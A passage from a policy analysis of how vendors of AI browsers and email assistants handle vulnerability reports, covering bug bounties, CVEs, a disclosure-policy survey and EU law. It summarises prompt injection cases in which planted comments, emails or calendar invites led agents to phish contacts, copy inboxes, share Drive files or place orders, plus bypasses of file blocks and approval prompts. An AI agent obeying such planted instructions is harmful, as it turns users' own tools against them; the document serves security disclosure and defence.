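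Neither company size nor severity scores explain the payments well. Perplexity paid as much as Google, and Microsoft paid more than two-thirds as much as Google, even though the Edge flaw scored 4.2 and the Chrome flaw scored 8.8. The low score for Edge is defensible, because a malicious extension can do a lot of harm without the agent. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set Chrome's score because the National Institute of Standards and Technology hadn't done so.

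Only the Chrome and Edge flaws received CVEs. A company that compared browsers by counting CVEs would find one BragJack flaw each in Chrome and Edge and none in Comet, which the researchers considered the worst case. A CVE also lets an administrator look up the Chrome flaw, see that Google fixed it in version 143.0.7499.192, and check which computers have an older version.

### Intent collision

In an intent collision, an AI agent treats a user's harmless request and an attacker's planted instructions as one task. In Zenity's demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post led the agent to a page with further instructions, and the agent then sent phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts. The planted steps looked like part of the task because the user had asked the agent to follow a stranger's post and fill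 something in.

Zenity reported the Atlas attacks to OpenAI in January 2026. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI acknowledged the report but hadn't patched the flaw by August, and the flaw was hard to patch because the attack relied on an AI browser's intended function. OpenAI shut Atlas down that month.

Anthropic received reports on Claude's extension in December 2025 and January 2026. It classed them as "informative", a bug bounty label for reports that contain useful information but don't require a fix. In the reported attacks, when a user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, hidden text in one of them could make Claude copy the inbox, share the user's whole Google Drive and take over their Slack account.

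Notebookcheck reports that Zenity first demonstrated the problem on Perplexity's Comet in March 2026, with a calendar invitation that made the agent read files on the user's computer. Perplexity responded by blocking addresses that lead to local files. Zenity got past the block by adding a prefix to the address, and later by adding an ending that made the file look like a permitted type.

It isn't clear how Google and Microsoft answered. Zenity got their agents to open pages on the user's own machine, where developers often run tools without a password, although both browsers had protections against this. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five vendors issued fixes and others argued that their products were working as intended, but it doesn't say which vendors argued this.

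### Refusals as researchers tell them

Almost everything known about these refusals comes from the people whose reports the vendors refused. They have good reason to publish a refusal, and most of them sell security products or services. Vendors seldom explain a refusal in public. When Opera explained why Brave's report on Neon had been closed, it turned out that a clerical mistake had closed it before Opera's own staff saw it. Perplexity may have closed the BioShocking report for a similarly mundane reason.

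Sometimes the public doesn't learn which vendor refused. Trail of Bits did not name the products in its January 2026 article because the affected vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. The firm may have wanted to avoid giving attackers a list of unfixed products, but it also spared those vendors embarrassment. Opera, which worked with Brave on a fix and a publication date, was named in the headline. If researchers generally followed Trail of Bits' practice, a vendor that cared only about its reputation would do better to decline coordinated disclosure.

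### Asking for the whole attack

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for rejecting the Washington report. An AI browser has a huge number of combinations of pages, logins and tools, and a security team can't treat each one as an emergency. Three products in the study met the preconditions for the theft but refused the test page's instructions, and their vendors couldn't tell from that result alone whether an attacker would need minutes or months more to succeed.

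OpenAI's fix for BioShocking fits the same standard, since LayerX's demonstration ended with login details in the attacker's hands.

The argument is weaker for Atlas, where the theft succeeded. Only the wording of the injection was unrealistic, and the researchers had simplified it because they were studying the browser's design. OpenAI had received Zenity's report in January, before the Washington tests ended, so it already knew that someone could take over Atlas with a planted comment. Together, the two reports covered everything OpenAI said was missing.

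Vendors don't usually require reports of older kinds of flaw to demonstrate a complete attack. Google's Project Zero reports individual flaws that an attacker would have to combine with others, and vendors fix nearly all of them before its deadline. Five companies paid for the BragJack findings, even though an attacker must first get a malicious extension into the victim's browser. Requiring a complete attack therefore holds prompt injection reports to a higher standard than reports of ordinary browser flaws, even though vendors agree that they can't rely on the model to refuse malicious instructions.

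Critics of the requirement can also argue that it rewards researchers for creating attacks. To demonstrate a theft, a researcher has to write text that steals data, and others may then copy it. This risk is real but probably small, because researchers can keep the text private and an attacker with a language model can easily produce new wordings.

The effect on repairs is more serious, because a report of one complete attack encourages the vendor to block that attack, as Perplexity did with local files. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had reported the broader problem that the same-origin policy was only as strong as the model's resistance to injections. That would still be true if a vendor taught the model to refuse one hostile page.

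### Two complete attacks on the same extension

Vendors don't always fix a flaw, even when researchers report a complete attack. In December 2025 Anthropic received two reports of ways to take over Claude's Chrome extension, one from Zenity and one from Koi, which described its attack in *ShadowPrompt*. Koi reported the attack on 26 December, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day and released a fix on 15 January.

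Koi's attack used a hidden frame on a hostile page to load a component from another company, Arkose Labs, that had a cross-site scripting flaw. A script in that component could send Claude a prompt, and the extension accepted it because it didn't require prompts to come from claude.ai itself. The fix was a strict check of the sender's address. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions of the extension would remain exposed until Arkose repaired its component.

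Zenity's attack also gave an outsider control of the extension, but the hostile text arrived in an email that the user had asked Claude to read. No address check can prevent that, because Claude is supposed to read the user's email. Anthropic's differing answers therefore seem to have depended less on how complete the evidence was than on whether a few lines of code could stop the attack.

That explanation doesn't fit every case. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* covers Manifold Security's claim that two flaws it had reported in the same extension were still there in July 2026, after eight updates. The flaws let a script start sensitive tasks with fake clicks, which ordinary code can check for.

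### What a vendor can patch

OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Most of the researchers in this dispute agree, but vendors can still use ordinary code to limit what a model does after an injection succeeds.

Such limits are hard to get right. OpenAI prevented Atlas from clicking the button that completes an Amazon purchase, but in one of Zenity's tests, Atlas filled the basket, changed the delivery address to the attacker's, and prompted Amazon's assistant, Rufus, to place the order. Perplexity's block on local files failed twice. Unlike a failure of the model, though, each of these failures has a definite cause that an engineer can find and remove.

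The broader fix would be to give the agent fewer powers, which is a commercial decision. A vendor that says risky behaviour is intended may be describing its choice accurately, but that doesn't show the choice was a good one.

Zenity's co-founder, Bargury, comes close to agreeing with the vendors about the label. In *PleaseFix* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, he writes of the new browsers' powers, "These are design choices, not vulnerabilities," but his company's website calls them vulnerabilities. The label matters because bug bounties pay for vulnerabilities and CVEs identify them. A dangerous feature that works as designed fits neither system well, so its discoverer may not be paid and its users may have no identifier to look up.

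### When the user has to approve

Some vendors argue that an attack isn't a vulnerability if the user must approve a step. The Washington tests offer some support for this view, since requests for confirmation often stopped the researchers' simple injections. Claude followed instructions in a frame from another site to change a page only after the user approved. LayerX also recommends confirmation, and argues that asking the user before the assistant copied anything from GitHub would have stopped the BioShocking attack.

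But an approval step protects users only if they see the request and an attacker can't approve it for them. Zenity says its attack on Claude worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. Manifold's fake clicks got past a check meant to confirm that a real person had acted. In the attack on Claude's Dispatch feature that Weizman reported in May 2026, the malicious extension clicked the approval buttons itself. Anthropic accepted that report as valid, so it evidently doesn't think an approval step is always enough to protect users.

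Anthropic took a different view of a flaw in Claude Desktop two months later. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) describes how Forever Security examined the browsers built into five tools for programmers. Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code allow a page in a project to read only the files in that project's folder. The rule didn't cover background scripts started by the page, which could read any file on the computer, including passwords and keys. An attacker could steal them all if a programmer opened a hostile project and clicked one link.

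Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because a programmer must first confirm that they trust the project's folder. Weizman told Zorz that everyone accepts this prompt because the tools are unusable otherwise, so it "provides zero protection to the user". He gave no figures, and "zero" is probably too strong, since a suspicious programmer can still refuse. The vendors could also reply that a trusted project can often run its own code, which could read the same files without the browser.

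Even so, both products had a rule meant to stop the page from reading files outside its folder, and the rule failed. Someone who trusts a folder hasn't obviously agreed to let a page in it read the rest of the disk.

Anthropic's own decisions look inconsistent from outside. It declined Forever Security's report of 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. If the two described the same flaw, the trust prompt can't have been a sufficient reason to decline, and the outcome may have depended on how each company wrote its report or who read it. VS Code and OpenAI's Codex still had no fix on 29 October. Codex had no folder rule, and OpenAI hadn't answered Forever Security's report of 27 July.

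## Disclosure policies and the law

A researcher who finds a way to steal mail through an AI assistant can check the vendor's disclosure policy before reporting the flaw. A useful policy states where to send reports, which flaws the vendor accepts reports about, and whether researchers risk a lawsuit. Many vendors don't have one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked at 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found no way to report a flaw to 96 of them (36%). Only 48 vendors (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws.

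### The sample and the method

The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh, chose vendors from the market research company Gartner's lists for nine kinds of AI product, such as code assistants and data science platforms. None of the nine categories covers browsers or email clients, although the sample includes Brave, OpenAI and Google. The team counted each company once and excluded those that had only added a chatbot to their website.

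For each vendor, the team searched bug bounty platforms, the web, security.txt files (where websites list their security contacts), and then the company's own site. They collected documents from 168 vendors, 21 of which offered only a contact address or channel. They divided the text into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal promises. They also took 422 passages from the 48 policies that mentioned AI and labelled each by topic. Two researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

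Archived versions of the policies show 205 AI-related changes up to August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Few vendors followed before 2023. Seven companies changed their rules that year, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Piao and colleagues say that Asana, which makes project management software, accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020 (March in one passage, June in another). That date looks wrong, because Willison only coined the term in 2022.

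The team also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. The comparison is weak evidence about which flaws matter most, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which would miss a stolen email that nobody noticed.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive

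Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors address AI flaws in their policies. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mozilla, encourage reports of AI flaws and explain what they want. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, paid nothing for AI issues but accepted them through a separate form or address. The 115 "silent" vendors have a policy or a contact but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive".

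The label "restrictive" is misleading because 96 of the 103 vendors in that group have no reporting channel, and only seven refuse AI reports outright. A start-up may lack a security address simply because it hasn't set one up. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may also still fix AI flaws. The code editor Cursor has no AI rules in its policy, but it has fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. The group counts also don't quite match the headline figure of 48 vendors that mention AI, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53.

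The policies mention specific AI flaws 140 times. The table gives the counts for some of them.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a vendor's model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a false statement by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, jailbreaking in 3 of 11, and hallucination in 1 of 7. Some percentages in the paper's text differ from these counts. For example, the rate for hallucination is 17% in one place and 14% in another, and only 14% matches the count. The counts are also very small for a sample of 264 vendors. The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection represents only ten mentions.

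Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that their policies described by the harm caused, such as access to someone else's data. These flaws were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. A researcher with an attack like the one on Superhuman Mail would therefore do better to title the report "an outsider can read a user's email" than "prompt injection".

### Why vendors exclude AI flaws

Eight vendors excluded AI flaws that had no demonstrable security impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a language model. Five objected that some results couldn't be reproduced, four considered the risk low, and two argued that they couldn't patch the flaw. Google's further reason for refusing jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session.

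Google's reason is a good one for jailbreaks, since the person who tricks the model is the one who sees the result, but it doesn't apply to indirect injections, which harm someone else. Reproducing an attack can be difficult for the vendor's staff, but an attack that usually fails can still harm many people. The argument about patches is the weakest for consumer products. Superhuman couldn't guarantee that its model would never follow a stranger's instructions, but it could disable the vulnerable features.

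Brave's bug bounty policy excluded "AI misuse" and "issues with models", although people could still report such problems outside the bounty. At about the time this exclusion applied, Brave disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Comet. The two positions are compatible if, as Brave argued, the fault was in how Comet handled a page, but a researcher reading Brave's policy would have had trouble telling such a fault from an issue with the model. Brave now pays double for flaws in its own browsing agent, so the old exclusion is weak evidence of how it would treat such a report today.

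The survey's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which contrast abuse risks with security flaws that need a fix. Google wrote the line for a programme that accepted reports of abuse risks, to explain that a risky feature often needs protection against large-scale misuse and shouldn't simply be switched off. Piao and colleagues nonetheless cite it as an example of how vendors justify leaving harmful content out of scope.

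### Do AI flaws need their own rules?

Piao and colleagues offer two readings of their results. Under the first, a flaw is defined by its effect. If private data leaks, the vendor should fix the leak whether the attacker used SQL or an English sentence, and an ordinary disclosure policy already covers it. They note that 82% of vendors have no rules specific to AI, but that figure is poor evidence of what vendors think because it includes the 96 that have no reporting channel.

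On the second reading, AI flaws are different because engineers can't patch a model the way they patch a program. They can retrain it or add filters, but this only lowers the failure rate. Some vendors already send AI reports to a separate address, and companies that have long run bounty programs, such as Google and Microsoft, have written special rules.

For browsers and mailboxes, the first reading settles whether a theft counts as a vulnerability, but not how to judge the proof. Ordinary policies are written for attacks that either work or don't, so they need an extra rule for an attack that works in four runs out of ten.

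### What the main vendors accept now

Several vendors have rewritten their rules since the survey. The table gives the terms that matter most for an attack on a browser or mailbox. Most come from the vendors' own pages. Some of the conditions and payments come from three SecurityWeek articles (*OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and a 2025 article on Copilot) and from The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025). A dash means the cited terms don't settle the point.

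| Programme | When a prompt injection counts | Proof required | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty | An outsider's text makes a user's agent leak data or do harm | Works at least 50% of the time | $7,500 |
| Google, Chrome's agent | It acts or takes data without a real chance for the user to refuse, or bypasses a defence | A demonstrated breach | $20,000 |
| Google, other AI products | It changes the victim's account or leaks data | – | $20,000 |
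| Microsoft, Copilot | It harms someone other than the attacker | A specific security impact | $30,000 |
| Anthropic, public bounty | – | Steps that reproduce the flaw | – |
| Superhuman, bounty | Not mentioned, and Superhuman Mail is out of scope | An exploitable flaw, not a theoretical one | $30,000 for Grammarly, $13,000 for Superhuman |

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In 2024 it generally paid nothing for reports of problems with its models, though it promised legal protection to people who researched them. In March 2026 it opened a bounty for safety problems, including hijacked agents (OpenAI, 2026).

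The 50% rule excludes some dangerous attacks along with flukes. Opera could reproduce Brave's attack on Neon in only 10% of attempts, so the attack would fail OpenAI's test. But an attacker who made seven independent attempts at that rate would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^7). OpenAI also does not specify how many attempts a researcher should make. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, a researcher who makes ten attempts has a 38% chance of getting fewer than five successes and appearing to miss the threshold.

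*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's AI bounty in October 2025. Google probably won't pay for a prompt injection that only makes Gemini write something odd, but will pay for the damage an injection does. That would explain why SecurityWeek reports that prompt injection is out of scope, while heise online's *Google* says the bounty covers injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. The two outlets also differ on the top reward, which heise online puts at $30,000 for particularly dangerous exploits.

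Microsoft likewise rates an injection by the harm it causes. But its Copilot rules have a broader exclusion for any category of flaw for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Microsoft is presumably always doing that for prompt injection, so it could use this clause to refuse payment for almost any new injection.

Google's $20,000 reward for Chrome dates from December 2025 and may no longer apply. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, from May 2026, reports that Google has since lowered some rewards, including in Chrome's programme. Maximum rewards are also a poor guide to typical payments. OpenAI paid $5,000 for a serious ChatGPT flaw that it fixed in 2026, an amount Willison thought "a bit cheap". Piao and colleagues found public AI rewards for 33 bounty programmes, of which 20 used the same prices for AI flaws as for others, nine usually paid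 more and four paid less.

Anthropic closed its unpaid reporting programme in May 2026 and directed researchers to its bounty programme, according to the notice on HackerOne. Under the bounty programme's rules, also on HackerOne, a report earns nothing unless it is detailed enough to reproduce the flaw. Perplexity's bounty programme paid as much as Google's for BragJack, an attack that didn't use prompt injection.

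### A mail client with no clear way in

Superhuman's bug bounty covers its websites, browser extensions and apps, but not Superhuman Mail, the product from which PromptArmor extracted dozens of emails. In the March 2026 version of its policy, Superhuman says it is still working on a new programme for Mail. In an earlier version, it asked researchers to email reports about Mail to its security team. Superhuman replaced that version on 15 December 2025, ten days after PromptArmor's first report.

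Under the current rules, researchers also may not contact the company by email, and it may close the report of anyone who tries. Yet the same document ends with a security email address for questions. A careful researcher with a new attack on Superhuman Mail could reasonably conclude that there is no permitted way to report it. Superhuman handled PromptArmor's report very well, so its practice may be better than its policy, but a researcher who has never dealt with the company has only the policy as a guide.

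Two other exclusions could affect reports of AI attacks. Superhuman doesn't accept reports that a content security policy falls short of "best practices", so a researcher would need to show that data can be stolen, not just that the policy allows too many addresses. It also excludes agents that other developers build on its platform, understandably, since it doesn't control their code. But a user who loses data through one of these agents may not know who made it.

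### Permission to publish

OpenAI (2025) asks researchers not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix, and then agrees a publication date with them. It sets no limit on how long the fix may take. For flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also sets no fixed deadline, but it reserves OpenAI's right to publish if the vendor hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence". A researcher who reports a flaw to OpenAI would be wise to claim the same right in the first email.

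OpenAI also generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers. One argument for this is that users have nothing to install after a server-side fix. But much of an AI assistant runs on the vendor's servers, so many of its flaws will never appear in a public database.

Some programmes are stricter. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which covers ways around the safeguards on its models, admits researchers by application and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easier to justify for a working jailbreak, which might help someone do serious harm, than for a flaw that exposes users' mail, because users who knew about the flaw could protect themselves by switching the feature off.

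### When the model belongs to another company

Many AI products send users' requests to a model that another company runs. If a stranger's email makes such a product leak data, the model has followed the instructions in the email, but the app has given the model access to the mailbox and loaded the image that carried the data out.

It is usually best to report a flaw first to the company that can stop the harm soonest, which in most cases in this field is the app's vendor. The vendor can block outside images, remove a tool or ask the user before sending anything, without changing the model. The model's supplier could train it to refuse that kind of email, but this would take longer and wouldn't close the route by which data leaves the app. The supplier should also be told if the same text takes over its model in several unrelated apps. In that case, the researcher can describe the text without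 naming an app that is still exposed.

Vendors' rules can make it hard to report a flaw in an AI feature. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. OpenAI's safety bounty covers hijacked agents, but the examples it gives are OpenAI's own products, and it excludes jailbreaks. Both companies could therefore reject a report about another company's assistant built on OpenAI's model, with the app's vendor blaming the model and OpenAI blaming the app. Superhuman's bounty excludes flaws in the outside services the company uses, which could have the same effect.

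Piao and colleagues recommend that an app's vendor either accept all reports and forward those that concern the model, or name the models it uses and link to their makers' policies. Forwarding is better for the researcher, who often can't tell from outside which company's model produced a response or which part of the product failed.

### The legal risk of testing

In the United States, a vendor's lawyers may see a security test as a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue over it. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, meaning tests that aim to find or fix a flaw and are designed to avoid harm. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. The tests also usually require an account, which the vendor can close if the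 researcher breaks its terms of service.

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. In the survey, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI contained one, compared with 18% of those that didn't. In total, about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, offered a safe harbour. Vague legal conditions were common. Of the policies without AI rules that required researchers to obey the law, three-quarters didn't name a specific law.

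Attacks on AI assistants often run through companies that haven't promised researchers safe harbour. Brave's attack on Perplexity's Comet involved a comment on Reddit and a message in Gmail, and a safe harbour from Perplexity couldn't bind Reddit or Google. OpenAI's safety bounty requires researchers who test connections through MCP, a standard way of linking assistants to outside services, to obey those services' terms as well. Testers can avoid much of the legal risk by building their own web pages, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner did, but then they can't show that the attack works on a popular site.

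*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to commit not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Protection from suspension matters more for AI than for most software, because vendors monitor for hostile prompts and careful testers send many of them.

HackerOne's records now have a field for an AI safe harbour, separate from the one for its general "Gold Standard" promise. Superhuman has adopted the general promise, but the AI field in its entry is empty, as it was for the programme that Anthropic closed. An empty field doesn't mean that a company has refused to offer an AI safe harbour, and the general promise should cover a test that steals the researcher's own mail. An AI safe harbour is more useful to someone studying biased or dangerous answers, because a court might not consider that work security research.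 Scope is the bigger worry for Superhuman Mail, because the company's promise applies to activities "conducted in accordance with this policy", and the policy doesn't include that product.

### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

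Whether the act covers an AI assistant depends on how people get it. Comet is a program that users install, so the act covers both it and the Perplexity servers it needs to work. The act generally doesn't cover an assistant that exists only as a website, though another EU law, NIS2, requires many cloud providers to report significant incidents. Remote processing is included only if the software was designed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility, so the act probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that an app rents from another company.

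The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so a vendor can't avoid the duty by calling prompt injection a safety issue. But the duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count, so none of the tests on researchers' own accounts would have triggered it. Real thefts through an assistant leave so little trace that the vendor may never have that evidence.

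While the EU was drafting the act, security specialists objected that a government store of unfixed flaws would be worth attacking, and that some governments might use the flaws for spying. The final text reduces the first danger somewhat by allowing the authorities to delay passing on a report in exceptional cases. The objection is weaker for a prompt injection on a vendor's server, because the vendor may be able to block the attack before many officials have read about it.

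A later part of the act could do more for researchers, because it requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and an address for reports from 11 December 2027. Many of the 96 vendors without a reporting channel will then need one if they sell covered products in the EU. The act doesn't require vendors to pay for reports, and it doesn't give researchers a safe harbour.

### A standard report for AI flaws

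*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow rules of conduct. Vendors would run programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour, and a shared centre would pass each report to every company the flaw may affect.

The form covers details that ordinary bug reports often omit, such as the system version, the session in which the flaw appeared and how often it occurs. Those details would have settled several disputes about AI browsers. For example, they would have clarified what LayerX meant when it listed Anthropic's patch as failed.

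The centre could spare researchers from contacting every vendor themselves, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner did with seven and LayerX did with six. Several of those vendors never replied. A centre could send one report to all of them and record who answered. It could also forward a report from an app's vendor to the supplier of its model. CERT/CC already does similar work for ordinary software, so the centre wouldn't have to be a new kind of institution, but it would need staff who can test language models.

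One objection to a broad scope is that it would overwhelm security staff with complaints about rude or mistaken answers. OpenAI and Google both argue that bounties don't suit such problems, because nobody can fix them one at a time. A vendor could address this objection by accepting all reports but paying only for some, as OpenAI once did through its feedback form. Secrecy is a harder problem, because each additional company that receives an unfixed attack could leak it, and a prompt injection is easy to copy. The centre might therefore have to tell most vendors only which kind of flaw to look for, and share the exact text only with those that can reproduce the problem.

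A standard form also doesn't prove that a report is true, because a language model can fill in every field convincingly for a flaw that doesn't exist.

### More reports and less time

By the spring of 2026, false reports of that kind were already a burden. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described how autonomous agents were flooding maintainers with reports that lacked details and often identified no real flaw. In March, Google stopped accepting AI-generated reports in its bounty program for open-source software and began to require better proof, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Security Affairs reported that the Internet Bug Bounty had paused all new submissions.

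Accurate reports can also cause trouble when there are too many of them. Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates fixes for large open-source projects, wrote on the oss-sec mailing list in April that his projects already kept flaws secret for at most 90 days, and that their processes were "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in private. Willy Tarreau (2026), a Linux developer, replied that he was increasingly doing this. Nobody in the exchange measured how often two people with similar models find the same flaw. Treating all such flaws as public guards against the possibility that attackers already know about them, but it can put users at risk while they wait for a fix.

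In open-source projects, a fix can reveal the flaw because developers discuss it in public. Jericho's *vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026) describes a Linux case from May in which an outsider spotted the change that repaired a secret flaw and published it. Willison's *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) relays a case from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after developers shared a patch, strangers were probing his website for the same weakness. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's finding that his own AI agents could find the exploit from a rough description.

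Keeping a flaw secret also fails when too many people know about it. In August 2026 the security company Wiz used AI models to find a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites. According to a timeline that Willison reproduces, another security firm mistakenly published a video of its working attack in October, after details leaked shortly before the planned release. Exploits were circulating before the patch was out. The process took about two months, well within the usual 90 days.

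Attackers can learn less from a fix to an AI assistant if the vendor makes it on its own server, where they can't read the new code. But they can compare old and new versions of software that users install, such as Comet or Claude's Chrome extension. They can also use their own agents to look for the original flaw, as the Cato researchers did with Copilot.

Companies that search for flaws with AI disagree about how long to allow for fixes. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, OpenAI expects its models to find more complex bugs, which may take longer to fix. Anthropic, like Project Zero, is moving to a 30-day deadline for serious flaws. According to its dashboard of this work (Anthropic, 2026), it pays outside firms to check Claude's findings and sends maintainers only those that pass. This should spare maintainers many false reports, but they will still have less time to deal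 with each real one.

Thirty days should be enough for most vendors of AI browsers and email tools to fix a flaw that leaks data. Opera and Superhuman both acted within one working day.
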